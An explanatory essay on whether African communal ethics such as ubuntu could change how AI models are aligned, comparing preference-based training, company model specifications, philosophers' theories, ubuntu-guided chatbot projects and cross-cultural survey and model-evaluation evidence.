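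Zhi-Xuan and Gabriel contributed, with many others, to a broader proposal, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). It argues that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm society if the operator has bad incentives. For example, a social media user wants real friendships, but the platform measures daily visits and investors look at quarterly revenue. The paper proposes "thick" models of value, which would record why people care about something and how it relates to their other commitments. Such a model could in principle represent trust in a community as something people share. The paper concedes that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

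### What companies write down

To train a model, leading companies now use written descriptions of how it should behave as well as raters' choices. In one method, a model compares two answers using a written principle, and its choices train the reward model as a person's would. Halpern and colleagues point out that this shifts the problem of disagreement from answers to principles, since someone must choose the principles and decide what happens when they conflict.

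*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) is Anthropic's guide for its model Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to benefit society as well as its users, without doing anything dangerous, immoral or dishonest. In its announcement, Anthropic explained that it gives reasons for its rules because it expects this to instil good values more reliably during training. The constitution compares Claude to a building contractor, who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people.

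OpenAI calls its equivalent the Model Spec. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI describes the first as the foundation. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers who build products with the model give instructions within them, and users give instructions within those. Other people are covered mainly by harm minimisation, which applies to the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and by care, which includes attention to "the circumstances of those affected" and respect for relevant social norms.

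The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The case of the brother's school fees is a hard one. Faithfulness to intent favours writing the refusal, care favours at least mentioning what it will mean for the brother, and reasonable people could disagree about how hard the assistant should press the point.

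Both companies therefore go beyond satisfying the user, and describing their models as trained on individual preferences alone would be out of date. But they still start from the person giving the instructions. They treat society as a beneficiary and other people as parties whom the model should not harm. Neither role is the same as being a member of a community whose relationships are part of what is good. Edelman and colleagues also object that written principles are strings of text that need not commit their writers to any account of what a value is. The African Union's phrase about ubuntu and "collective community over individuality" would have the same defect if a company copied it into a constitution.

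### Is any of this Western?

It is fair to call preference-based alignment Western in a limited historical sense, because researchers at American and British universities and companies developed much of it and drew heavily on the economics dominant there. Smart and colleagues trace it to rational choice theory and to the idea that people's choices reveal their values.

A focus on individual preferences is a poor description of Western thought. Aristotle judged constitutions by whether rulers governed for the common advantage or their own. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, included the common good in his definition of law. In 1965 the Catholic Church's Second Vatican Council defined the common good as the social conditions that allow groups and individuals to reach their fulfilment, which is close to Gyekye's view. Pope Leo XIV, who inherits this teaching, devoted his first encyclical,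 *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

More radical Europeans also rejected the idea that the common good is the sum of private wishes. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished the general will, which aims at the common interest, from the "will of all", which adds up what individuals want. Karl Marx complained that the French Revolution's rights of man protected a person cut off from the community, and socialists after him built unions and cooperatives on the idea of solidarity. Menkiti would have agreed with much in both arguments.

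Liberals disagree among themselves too. Rawls rejected utilitarianism because it treats gains to one person as if they could make up for losses to another. A defender of human rights would not let a 70% majority settle every question, however many raters took part. The contrast is therefore between communal ethics and only one strand of liberal and economic thought, in which the task is to combine individuals' preferences.

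A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, set out by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, gives this strand serious support. Harsanyi assumed that every person, and whoever decides for them all, makes choices under risk that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the decision-maker prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. He showed that the decision-maker must then be maximising a weighted sum of everyone's utility. He argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that a person who did not know whose life she would lead should treat each life as equally likely.

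Real people may not be so consistent, and the decision-maker may not need to be. But even if Harsanyi was right, his theorem, one of the best-known arguments for aggregation, doesn't justify the training method companies usually use. It supports adding up how much people benefit, and pooled comparisons can rank answers in a different order, as in the admissions chatbot example.

The label also misclassifies people outside the West. Amartya Sen, who was born in Bengal, is among the best-known critics of the idea that choices reveal well-being, and Gabriel relies on him for the point about people who have learned to expect little. About a fifth of the world's Catholics live in Africa, so a Congolese bishop may hold an idea of the common good that is both African and Roman. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also train models on preference comparisons. This is weak evidence that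 the method is culturally neutral, since people can import a technique along with its assumptions, but it shows that a government can use communal language without changing how its country's engineers work.

A developer who wanted to abandon preferentism could therefore turn to Aquinas, Marx or Metz and get a different model each time. The goal of being "less Western" does not determine which to choose.

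### How a national policy could change a model's answers

A government that publishes a communal AI strategy can influence what models say in several ways. The most direct is a law that sets tests for models, such as China's quotas for refused test questions. Those quotas enforce the party-state's idea of harmony, so advocates of ubuntu may want to copy their precision but not their content. Laws elsewhere mostly require companies to assess risks, explain decisions or avoid discrimination, which can change a model's behaviour without promoting any particular idea of the good.

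Governments also buy AI and can attach conditions. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and show "ideological neutrality". The order explicitly tried to use procurement to shape models' values, although its effect on the models that companies sell to everyone else is hard to isolate. The European Parliament, by contrast, accepted its supplier's values instead of specifying its own. Smart and colleagues report that it adopted Claude for access to its archives, relying on Anthropic's claim that its constitutional method had aligned the model with human values, with no independent evaluation. An African ministry with a smaller budget and fewer specialists would find it even harder to specify its own values.

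A country can train a model itself, or pay for one. Switzerland's public universities released Apertus in September 2025 and trained its answers to contested questions with a "Swiss AI Charter", inspired by the country's constitutional values and habit of seeking consensus. African strategies lack this kind of link between a charter and an alignment target, though the Swiss link came from researchers rather than national policy. In the same month, Nigeria's government launched N-ATLaS, mainly to handle Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. Millions of people need a model that works in these languages more urgently than one trained on a particular theory of personhood. Local language data may bring local values into a model, but not necessarily the values in the national strategy.

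The cheapest approach is to write instructions for a model that someone else has trained. OpenAI's rules let developers direct its models within limits the company sets, so Ghana's health ministry could tell a clinic's chatbot to ask patients, before suggesting a treatment plan, whether they want relatives involved. The ministry would need no supercomputer or new law, but its officials would have to turn "community" into an instruction that a nurse would recognise as good practice. They could change the instruction the next day if patients disliked it. OpenAI would still set the limits, though, and could revise them without asking Ghana.

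## What would an AI system built on ubuntu do differently?

A health ministry that wanted its clinic chatbot to follow ubuntu would have to explain to the developer what that means in practice. Since about 2020, scholars have proposed what it might involve. Most proposals concern the harms developers should look for, the data they should use and the people they should consult. Few address how a system should respond to its users.

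### Harms that a fairness audit can miss

The computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi bases his critique of AI on what makes someone a person. He argues that the harms of AI, especially those of automated decisions, are in essence violations of relational personhood, according to the Berkman Klein Center's 2020 summary of his paper *From Rationality to Relationality*. Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, add that he thinks AI rests on a Western idea of rationality that excludes people who don't measure up to it.

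Suppose a lender in Lusaka scores applicants partly by whether their friends repay loans. Even if the score is accurate and free of ethnic bias, and everyone agreed to share the data, it gives each applicant a reason to drop her poorest friends. An ordinary fairness audit could miss that harm, but Mhlambi's approach would put it first. He accepts the delay this would bring. In an interview that the Berkman Klein Center (2020) quotes, he says that a process that seeks fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow".

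In a 2023 article, Mhlambi and the philosopher Simona Tiribelli apply ubuntu to autonomy. They object that AI ethics assumes people decide alone, when people form their plans with help from others. Gwagwa and colleagues quote a similar account by Ikuenobe, in which the community helps someone use her abilities and social knowledge to choose freely what her life plan requires. On this view, a companion chatbot that gradually replaces a teenager's friends reduces his autonomy even if he wants every conversation, because he loses the people who would have argued with him. Feminist philosophers in Europe and North America also defend relational autonomy, so a developer could adopt it without accepting ubuntu.

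Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, draws on ubuntu alongside Black feminist thought and theories of embodied cognition. In her 2021 article on algorithmic injustice, she asks developers to start with the people a system is most likely to hurt, to seek understanding before prediction, and to expect the meaning of fairness to change. A school district that wanted to predict which girls would drop out would first have to find out why girls leave, and it may not need a model if they leave because the school has no toilets.

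### Metz on maximising utility

In *African Reasons Why Artificial Intelligence Should Not Maximize Utility*, Metz (2021) comes closer to saying what a system should choose. He gives four reasons why it would be immoral for AI systems to maximise utility (roughly, total well-being), which he labels human dignity, group rights, family first and self-sacrifice. The examples below illustrate each reason.

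Human dignity rules out some ways of increasing total well-being. A hospital AI system that maximised well-being might enrol patients in a dangerous drug trial without telling them, if the results would save more people later. Metz argues that the patients' capacity for community gives them a dignity that forbids this. Kant would forbid it too, and Metz expects his own reasons to appeal to people from many traditions.

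Group rights protect peoples and cultures as well as their members. A company that wanted its translation model to do the most good might spend everything on Swahili and Hausa, and nothing on a language with five thousand speakers. If those speakers have a right as a group to keep their language alive, doing the most good overall isn't enough to justify that choice. This argument is hard to reconcile with Metz's later theory, in which a group has no worth comparable to a person's. He could reply that the right protects the members' relationships with one another.

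The "family first" principle matters most for a personal assistant. Suppose a man lets an AI agent manage his money. A strictly utilitarian agent would pay for his mother's blood-pressure tablets or a stranger's malaria treatment, whichever did more good. In a talk summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Metz says that a long-standing communal tie is a reason to save one's mother before a stranger. The summary adds that Western theories support the same intuition for different reasons, so the practical difference may be small. The principle is also dangerous in public systems, because a housing ministry whose software put officials' cousins first would be corrupt regardless of the philosophy behind it.

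The appeal to self-sacrifice is surprising, as Metz acknowledges, because utilitarians are known for demanding sacrifices. But they count the giver's welfare like anyone else's, so a strict utilitarian must call it a mistake for a grandmother to give up a treatment worth ten units to her so that a grandchild can have schooling worth eight, even though many people would admire her. An AI system that respected such sacrifices would need to be sure they were voluntary, since a family can also pressure a grandmother into giving up her treatment.

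Metz's arguments don't directly refute the usual training method, since pooled comparisons don't maximise utility. The arguments have more force against systems that allocate ambulances or spend a user's money.

### Who counts, and who may know

Gwagwa and colleagues want ubuntu to guide how people apply principles such as justice, not to replace them. Their main concern is inclusion. They distinguish people who appear in no database, people who are only partly represented in the data, and people who are in the data but are ignored by companies because they have little money. Better sampling could help the first two groups, but it wouldn't help a herder whom a bank already has data on and doesn't want as a customer. A developer who took ubuntu seriously would therefore have to ask who a product is for as well as whether its training data are representative.

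More controversially, Van Norren reads ubuntu as favouring openness within a group over individual privacy, while calling for stronger protection of the group's own privacy. Protecting group privacy would address a real gap. If an insurer learns that a village has high rates of diabetes, it can raise premiums for everyone there without identifying anybody, and individual consent forms don't prevent this. But openness within the group could be disastrous. A clinic app that showed a woman's HIV result to her husband's family might expose her to violence. A developer can protect the group's data from outsiders and still let each patient decide what to share within the group.

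Van Norren also expects AI care for the elderly to be more controversial in Africa than elsewhere, because looking after elders builds the carer's moral personhood. On this view, a robot that bathed an old man would save his daughter time but also deprive her of a chance to grow as a person. Software that helped her care for him at home would be welcome. The daughter might still prefer the robot, and philosophers who praise care should also ask why sons so seldom provide it.

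*The Ubuntu Way* offers four principles for AI in health research: communalism and openness, harmony and support, research priorities that empower communities, and community-oriented decision-making. Much of this repeats familiar standards such as transparency and accountability, as Odero, Nderitu and Samuel intended, but two of their demands go further. Researchers should begin an AI project only if the infrastructure exists to share the resulting technology fairly, and they may need approval from the community and its gatekeepers as well as each participant's consent. A team with a promising tuberculosis detector would have to stop if no local clinic could ever run it, and might have to stop if a chief objected, even if every patient agreed. Odero and colleagues concede that "the community" is unclear, and that ubuntu historically applied to one's own or related ethnic groups, with outsiders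 regarded as less human.

### Karabo and UbuntuGuard

Attempts to build or test such systems are rare. The most direct is Karabo, a South African counselling chatbot described in *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers extracted 5,711 short exchanges from about 31,000 synthetic therapy sessions. They then had an OpenAI model rewrite the counsellor's replies in five steps: adding ubuntu, simplifying the English, replacing clinical terms such as "depression" with everyday descriptions, inserting Bible verses, and inserting African proverbs. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the rewritten exchanges and gave it instructions based on ubuntu.

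Three psychologists rated samples of the rewritten data out of five. The ubuntu, plain-English and non-clinical changes scored 3.82, the proverbs 3.86 and the scripture 2.36. Forane and colleagues attribute the low score for scripture to the secular norms of Western psychology. That explanation is doubtful, since they also report that two of the three psychologists are grounded in African psychology. A counsellor who values faith could still object to a system that treats clients as Christian by default.

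It is also uncertain how well the data represents ubuntu. The framework is based on connectedness, competency and consciousness, but the description of the rewriting step defines the "3Cs" as control, commitment and challenge, which are terms from resilience research. The published instructions to Karabo also have "Contentedness" where "Connectedness" should be. The researchers acknowledge that the rewriting model learned about ubuntu from mostly Western data.

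No real users took part. The researchers entered nine invented cases they had written with psychologists and scored the conversations for naturalness, clarity and coherence. Those scores were mostly high, but an answer can be fluent without being communal. Their evaluation criteria include no comparison with the original GPT-4o-mini, so the effect of the ubuntu training is unknown.

In the conversations, the difference appears modest. In one, a school leaver who has become the family's main earner wants "to live a bit". Karabo replies that this is fine, and suggests finding a balance and talking to someone trusted. Many ordinary chatbots would give the same advice. In another, a user who fears being cast out by the family wants to try music, and Karabo recommends doing enjoyable things even if others want something different. Forane and colleagues consider this too individualistic and would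 have preferred Karabo to assure the user that the family values them. But Karabo couldn't know that, and the assurance would be false and possibly dangerous for someone whose family really was about to throw them out.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) is a larger project with a looser connection to ubuntu philosophy. It tests whether models can spot rule-breaking answers in ten African languages. The benchmark starts from questions by 155 health workers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for an assistant, other models wrote conversations that followed or broke those rules, and Google Translate produced the African-language versions. Fourteen of the fifteen models did worse when both the rules and the conversation were in an African language than when both were in English. One OpenAI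 safety model's score fell from 95 to 52 on a hundred-point accuracy measure.

That finding is urgent for anyone deploying a chatbot in Igbo or Zulu, but the evaluation doesn't test ubuntu, because no step in its construction depends on a theory of persons or community. A model could score perfectly by enforcing individual rights. Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing the results when people use an ubuntu-trained assistant and a standard one.

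### A nurse's question

An invented case shows what researchers might look for in such a trial. A nurse in Durban sends her relatives 3,000 rand a month. A course in critical care would raise her salary, but it costs 36,000 rand, the same as a year of those payments. She wants to stop the payments for a year to take the course, and asks an AI assistant whether she should. South Africans sometimes call this kind of family support "black tax", a term that many who pay it dislike. The verdicts below are inferences from the philosophers' theories.

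If the assistant satisfies her stated preference, it says yes and helps her write to the family. If it looks for her considered preference, it first checks what she knows. Her hospital may sponsor the course, or she may not have realised that the money pays her cousin's school fees. She might change her mind if she learned this, but the answer still depends entirely on what she would want.

Menkiti would start from her obligations, because he thinks people become persons by taking on obligations. That makes the course easy to justify if it lets her support more relatives later, and harder if she wants it only for herself. Gyekye would also consider her duties early, but he thinks she has dignity and talents of her own, and the standing to reject a custom. His list of common goods suggests she should protect what her relatives need to live decently before paying for what they would merely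 like.

Metz would care how she decides as well as what she decides. Stopping the money without warning would damage a shared way of life even if everyone ended up richer. He would have her look for a plan the family could regard as theirs, such as half-payments for two years. Her relatives owe her solidarity too, and they are failing her if they value her only as a source of cash. Wishing her well for her own sake gives them a reason to help her study.

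| Rule | The money pays her cousin's school fees, and he would have to leave | The money pays for her uncle's betting |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | Stop paying | Stop paying |
| Considered preference | Stop, if she still wants to once she knows | Almost certainly stop |
| Menkiti | Keep paying and postpone the course | Unclear, since he doesn't say which demands create duties |
| Gyekye | Protect the fees and look for savings elsewhere | Stop, since no basic need is at stake |
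| Metz | Don't stop alone; seek a shared plan that keeps the cousin in school | Stop the money, but try to keep the relationship |

If the relatives can manage for a year and are happy for her, all five rules favour the course. Most real cases may be closer to this than to a tragic choice. The rules disagree when someone would suffer and she no longer cares. Preference-based rules then give her no reason to consider the cousin, while all three philosophers do. The philosophers also disagree with each other, most clearly over how far she may put her own development first.

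An assistant following any of them hears only one side. It can't ask the cousin what he needs or the mother what she would accept, so it can't reach the agreement Metz wants. At most, it can ask who depends on the money, help the nurse prepare for the conversation and suggest terms. It should drop this approach if she mentions threats or violence. It also shouldn't assume that a daughter owes more than a son, which it could easily learn to do from data about who supports whom.

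### Is ubuntu too vague for a developer?

Yilma would say the nurse's case proves his point that developers can build values into technology only when the content of those values is clear enough. He argues that "a person is a person through others" doesn't meet that condition. People have treated ubuntu as a worldview, a doctrine, a theory of justice and a business philosophy, and he sees no straightforward way for a developer to turn it into a design.

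*Beyond a buzzword* (2025), an Afrika Techno Policy essay that the University of Cape Town republished, describes a pattern in the literature. Writers list problems such as bias or data colonialism, introduce ubuntu as an answer, praise care and solidarity, and stop before showing what would change. Examples are easy to find. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposes that AI should include "social/collective reasoning" and adds change or reaction as a third result alongside thinking and acting. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) connects ubuntu with transparent data collection and the involvement of affected communities, practices many people would support without appealing to ubuntu.

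The proposals also contradict one another. *The Ubuntu Way* links communalism with seeking "the greatest good for the greatest number", while Metz uses ubuntu to argue that AI shouldn't maximise utility. A developer who read both would get opposite advice about the system's basic aim.

Defenders can reply, with some support, that fairness and autonomy were vague too. Gwagwa and colleagues cite a survey of AI guidelines by Jobin and co-authors, which found agreement on principles such as justice and transparency but wide disagreement about what they mean and how to apply them. AI ethics kept fairness as a principle, and computer scientists wrote precise definitions of it, for example that a system's false alarms should be equally common in every group. They then proved that several attractive definitions usually can't all hold at once. People still disagree about fairness, but developers can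 now test systems against a definition, and critics can challenge a specific one.

The comparison shows only that people can fix this kind of vagueness. Progress so far has been slow. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) notes that ubuntu has received some attention in human-computer interaction research for twenty years, but finds that writing on AI and ubuntu's idea of trust tends to be superficial. In response, it derives principles for designing trustworthy AI from African scholarship outside the AI debate.

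Some of the philosophy is already specific. Yilma concentrates on the maxim and on definitions of ubuntu, but Metz breaks harmony into parts that a rater could look for. A company could ask raters which of two answers leaves more room for a shared decision, or which shows more concern for the cousin for his own sake.

Language models can also be trained on a moral theory. *MoralReason* (2025) rewarded them for choosing the action that a given theory favours in a dilemma. The models trained on utilitarian and duty-based theories clearly shifted towards the choices those theories favour, including in unfamiliar kinds of dilemma. Training for virtue ethics had little effect because the original model already tended to make the choices it favours. To train a model on ubuntu, someone would have to write hundreds of dilemmas and mark the right answers, and followers of Menkiti and followers of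 Metz would mark the nurse's case differently.

So the developer can get a precise instruction only by choosing one philosopher's account of ubuntu. A ministry could honestly call the result "an assistant based on Metz's theory", but it would have much less right to call it "African values".

The objection therefore applies to most of the published proposals, but not to everything that could be proposed. Afrika Techno Policy itself identifies work in which relational ideas change the analysis. Some writers treat data as a commons that a community governs, so that one person's consent can't license a company to extract information about her neighbours. Mensah and van Wynsberghe reread ubuntu through African feminism, and count the damage that mining and electronic waste do to women farmers and carers among the harms of AI. The essay finds their reframing forceful but light on procedures. A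 developer could still use it to ask who lives next to the mine, a question that most audits omit.

### Could richer preferences do the same job?

An economist might say that none of this requires a new ethic. If the nurse loves her cousin, her preferences already include his welfare, and a good assistant will take it into account. Suppose the course would raise her welfare by ten units and lower her cousin's by fifteen. If she gives his welfare half the weight of her own, the net benefit is 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, which favors the course. If she gives it a weight of 0.8, the result is 10 − 12 = −2, and she should keep paying. She could also prefer deciding together, which would capture much of what Metz wants.

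This works well for someone who already accepts ubuntu. Her considered preferences would include her relatives, their trust in her and the way the family makes decisions, and the assistant's advice would hardly differ from Metz's. The approach also has an advantage over a system with communal values built in, because it doesn't impose those values on a user who has good reason to keep her distance from her family.

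This approach fails when a system adds up these preferences across a whole community. If everybody's concern for others counts, a popular man's welfare counts many times, through his own preferences and those of his friends. The welfare of a widow whom the village suspects of witchcraft counts once, or less than once if her neighbours want her to suffer. Metz's theory protects her because she is capable of community, even if nobody wants her in theirs. A developer could avoid the problem by ignoring what people want for others, but that would also remove the care that made the preferences richer.

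The nurse can also change the weight in her calculation, and if it falls to zero, her cousin no longer has a claim on her. On Gyekye's or Metz's view, she still owes him something, and her indifference is part of the problem. Both views also leave people free to dissent from their community, so neither requires an assistant to refuse her request. The assistant could mention once that her cousin would have to leave school, offer to help find another way to pay, and then write the message she asked for.

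## Do people's values and AI models' answers differ in the way these frameworks suggest?

Before changing an assistant's advice to the nurse in Durban, a developer would want to know whether South Africans and Americans think differently about family duty, and which view current models' answers favor. Advocates of communal AI ethics often assume that Africans put the community first, Westerners put the individual first, and AI models' answers reflect the Western view. Researchers have tested parts of these claims, mostly by asking people in many countries and then models the same questions.

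### What the World Values Survey measures

The World Values Survey has asked people about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981. Its 2017–2022 wave included 93,728 people in 64 countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Eight of the countries were African: Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Libya, Morocco, Nigeria, Tunisia and Zimbabwe. South Africa, whose courts and officials have made the most use of ubuntu, took part in earlier waves but not in this one.

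Researchers often summarise the answers on a two-axis map developed by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from a concern with economic and physical security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance, gender equality and political participation. The best survey evidence for a divide is that African countries mostly fall towards the traditional and security-minded corner, and the Protestant countries of northern Europe towards the opposite one.

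Neither axis measures communitarianism, however. The map uses ten questions about happiness, trust, authority, petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, priorities for the country and the qualities children should learn. None covers obligations to extended family, such as whether a nurse should pay her cousin's school fees. A Dane can also score high on self-expression and still gladly pay high taxes to support strangers.

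Answers about trust fit especially badly with the usual picture of African societies as more collectivist than Western ones. In surveys from this period, more than 70% of people in Denmark and Norway said that most people can be trusted, compared with about 2% in Zimbabwe. Distrusting strangers may be sensible where courts and police are unreliable, and Zimbabweans may do far more than Danes for their relatives. But the word "collectivist" covers both duty to family and solidarity with strangers, which are evidently different.

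Other evidence also counts against a single scale from individualist to collectivist. In *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (2002), Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier combined many studies and found that Americans of European descent were no less collectivist than Japanese or Koreans. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell looked at 65 countries' scores on psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism. When they grouped the countries by only one or two dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance. A developer who knows only that a country scores as collectivist therefore knows little about the rest of its culture.

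### Disagreement within Africa

Afrobarometer, a network of African researchers, interviews representative samples of adults face to face and covers many more African countries than the World Values Survey does. *Good neighbours?* (Dulani, Sambo and Dionne, 2016) reports its results on tolerance from 33 countries. On average, about nine in ten people would accept a neighbour from another ethnic group, but only 21% would accept a homosexual neighbour. That second figure ranged from 3% in Senegal to 67% in South Africa and 74% in Cape Verde. A model that assumed South Africans held the majority view across the 33 countries would be wrong about most of them, and if it assumed they all held the South African majority view, it would still be wrong about a third.

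This pattern holds for more than one question. Fischer and Schwartz, in *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (2011), analysed three international datasets and found that people's priorities generally differ far more within countries than between them. Countries can still differ on average, but a user's nationality is weak evidence of what she thinks about an arranged marriage.

Countries' values also change over time. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) traced 40 countries across the map over about two decades. They classified Zimbabwe as one of six that had clearly reversed direction, and dated its reversal to around 2012. Nigeria, Egypt and Morocco followed no clear path. Someone who calls a value "African" based on one survey may be describing only the decade when the survey was done.

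### The Moral Machine's clusters

The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail and it must kill one group or another. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Most visitors preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied between countries, which fell into three clusters.

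These clusters don't match the division between the Global South and the West. The "Southern" cluster consists mainly of Latin American countries and places with French influence, including France. The "Eastern" cluster groups Japan with Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. People in more collectivist countries showed a weaker preference for saving the young, which is consistent with respect for elders. People in more individualist countries showed a stronger preference for saving the larger number. This counts against equating individualism with indifference to the common good, since the aggregate conception recommends saving the larger number.

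The experiment is weak evidence about Africa. Its participants were volunteers with internet access, many of them young men, and several African countries had too few participants to analyse. They also had to choose between strangers, knowing little more than their age, sex and social status. Metz and Menkiti give the most weight to relationships between people, which the experiment left out.

### What people want from an AI system

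*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) addresses the question more directly because its participants rated AI answers. The 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They described their values and what they wanted from AI, and nearly all then had conversations with some of 21 models. They scored each answer on a sliding scale, which records both which answer a person prefers and how strongly. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, many on subjects such as abortion, religion and family.

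Only 118 participants, or 7.9%, were born in Africa, compared with 42% in the United States or the United Kingdom. Of the 118, 91 were born in South Africa, 19 in Nigeria, three in Ghana and one each in five other countries. None of the participants lived in Nigeria at the time. All were English-speaking internet users who did paid online tasks. One small model, Mistral-7B, ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall, but Kirk and colleagues also found that rankings from samples of 100 people were very noisy, so this is weak evidence of what Africans prefer.

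PRISM is more informative about disagreement in general. On average, participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100. They rated the importance of an AI system reflecting their own values at only 54, and these ratings varied widely. Even within the United States, no model could satisfy most people. The most popular one had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite out of four. Choosing a model based only on white Americans' preferences left other Americans worse off, although it looked good on average. A similar problem would arise if a ministry in Nairobi consulted only Kikuyu professionals and treated their views as representative of all Kenyans.

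Newer surveys on AI mostly ask about other things, such as trust. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed people in 47 countries, including Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, and found that people in emerging economies trust AI more than people in rich ones do. This doesn't show whether Nigerians, for example, want a chatbot to mention their families' interests, because people can trust a system without having thought about whose values it follows.

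These data support the claim that the South and the West differ on average over religion, authority and sexuality, but not the claim that the South is collectivist and the West individualist. They provide the least evidence on the most distinctive claims of ubuntu philosophers, which concern how people should make decisions together and what they owe one another.

### The early finding that models lean Western

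Early evidence on models was fairly consistent. In 2023 Atari and co-authors compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT models with survey data from around the world. The models' answers were most like those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and the resemblance weakened as a country's cultural distance from the United States grew. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere released GlobalOpinionQA, which combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. Models' default answers were again closest to opinion in the United States and some other rich countries. Prompting a model to answer as someone from another country would could change its answers, but sometimes produced stereotypes.

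Tao and co-authors placed five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map in 2024. They asked each model the map's ten questions and processed its answers in the same way as data from 107 countries, according to Nguyen and Ahmad's *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026). All five models landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Companies have since replaced these models, so the results are best read as a record of earlier models.

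### Current models know more than they use

Daryani and colleagues tested four much newer models: Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. They asked each model to estimate what share of a country's population would choose each answer, rather than to give its own opinion. They then measured how far the estimate was on the map from the country's latest survey result.

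When the question mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's true position. Guessing the midpoint of all the countries would have given an average error of about 0.40. Naming the country cut the models' error to between 0.15 and 0.24. The largest errors were mostly in East and Southeast Asia, not Africa. Three of the four models still placed countries slightly too far towards self-expression, and on average the estimates best fitted surveys four and a half to seven years older than the latest. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), an earlier test, found that models placed nearly all countries close together near the middle. Daryani and colleagues found much less of this clustering, perhaps because models have improved or because the researchers asked for a spread of answers.

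A model can know what Nigerians think without taking it into account when advising a Nigerian. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately. The study put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models in seven languages and compared their answers with those of people in 13 countries, including Egypt, Kenya and Morocco. The table shows how much each kind of prompt narrowed the gap between model and public, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with asking in English without mentioning a country. That baseline gap was between 0.31 and 0.37. A minus sign means the gap grew.

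| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question in the local language | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from Kenya" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from Kenya" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

All the models except Claude came closest to local opinion when explicitly asked to predict it. The gains were largest on religion and smallest on trust in institutions and democracy. Translating the question helped little, and it moved three of the models further from local opinion. Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because each model had to choose a single answer. If a country splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, even the majority's answer leaves a gap of 0.4.

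Wedgwood and colleagues also tested Jais, a model built for Arabic, on questions for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. When the models were asked to predict local people's answers, Jais's responses moved slightly further from those answers, while the responses of all four general models moved closer. Jais is much smaller than the models that beat it, so the result doesn't show that local models are a mistake. But a government can't assume that training a model in its own language will give the model local values.

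### Yoruba norms and family dilemmas

Few tests examine moral rules in an African language. *AfriNORM* (Gali, Belay and colleagues, 2026) includes 65 multiple-choice questions about what Yoruba norms require. In one, an elder enters a room where Ade is sitting and doesn't greet him. The correct answer is that Ade must greet the elder at once. One wrong option reflects general common sense, and the other is a plausible custom that the researchers made up.

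In English, GPT-5 got 98.5% right and Gemini 2.0 Flash 95.4%. In Yoruba, both got 89.2%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, fell from 85.9% to 52.3%, still above the 33% expected from guessing. GPT-5's drop is only six questions, so another set of questions could give a somewhat different figure. In Yoruba, GPT-5 chose the invented custom six times and the common-sense answer once. If models simply imposed Western habits, they should have chosen the common-sense answer more often. They seem instead to have misunderstood the language or the custom. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) supports this reading, since every model it evaluated did better in English than on average across 14 African languages, even on tasks such as sorting texts by topic.

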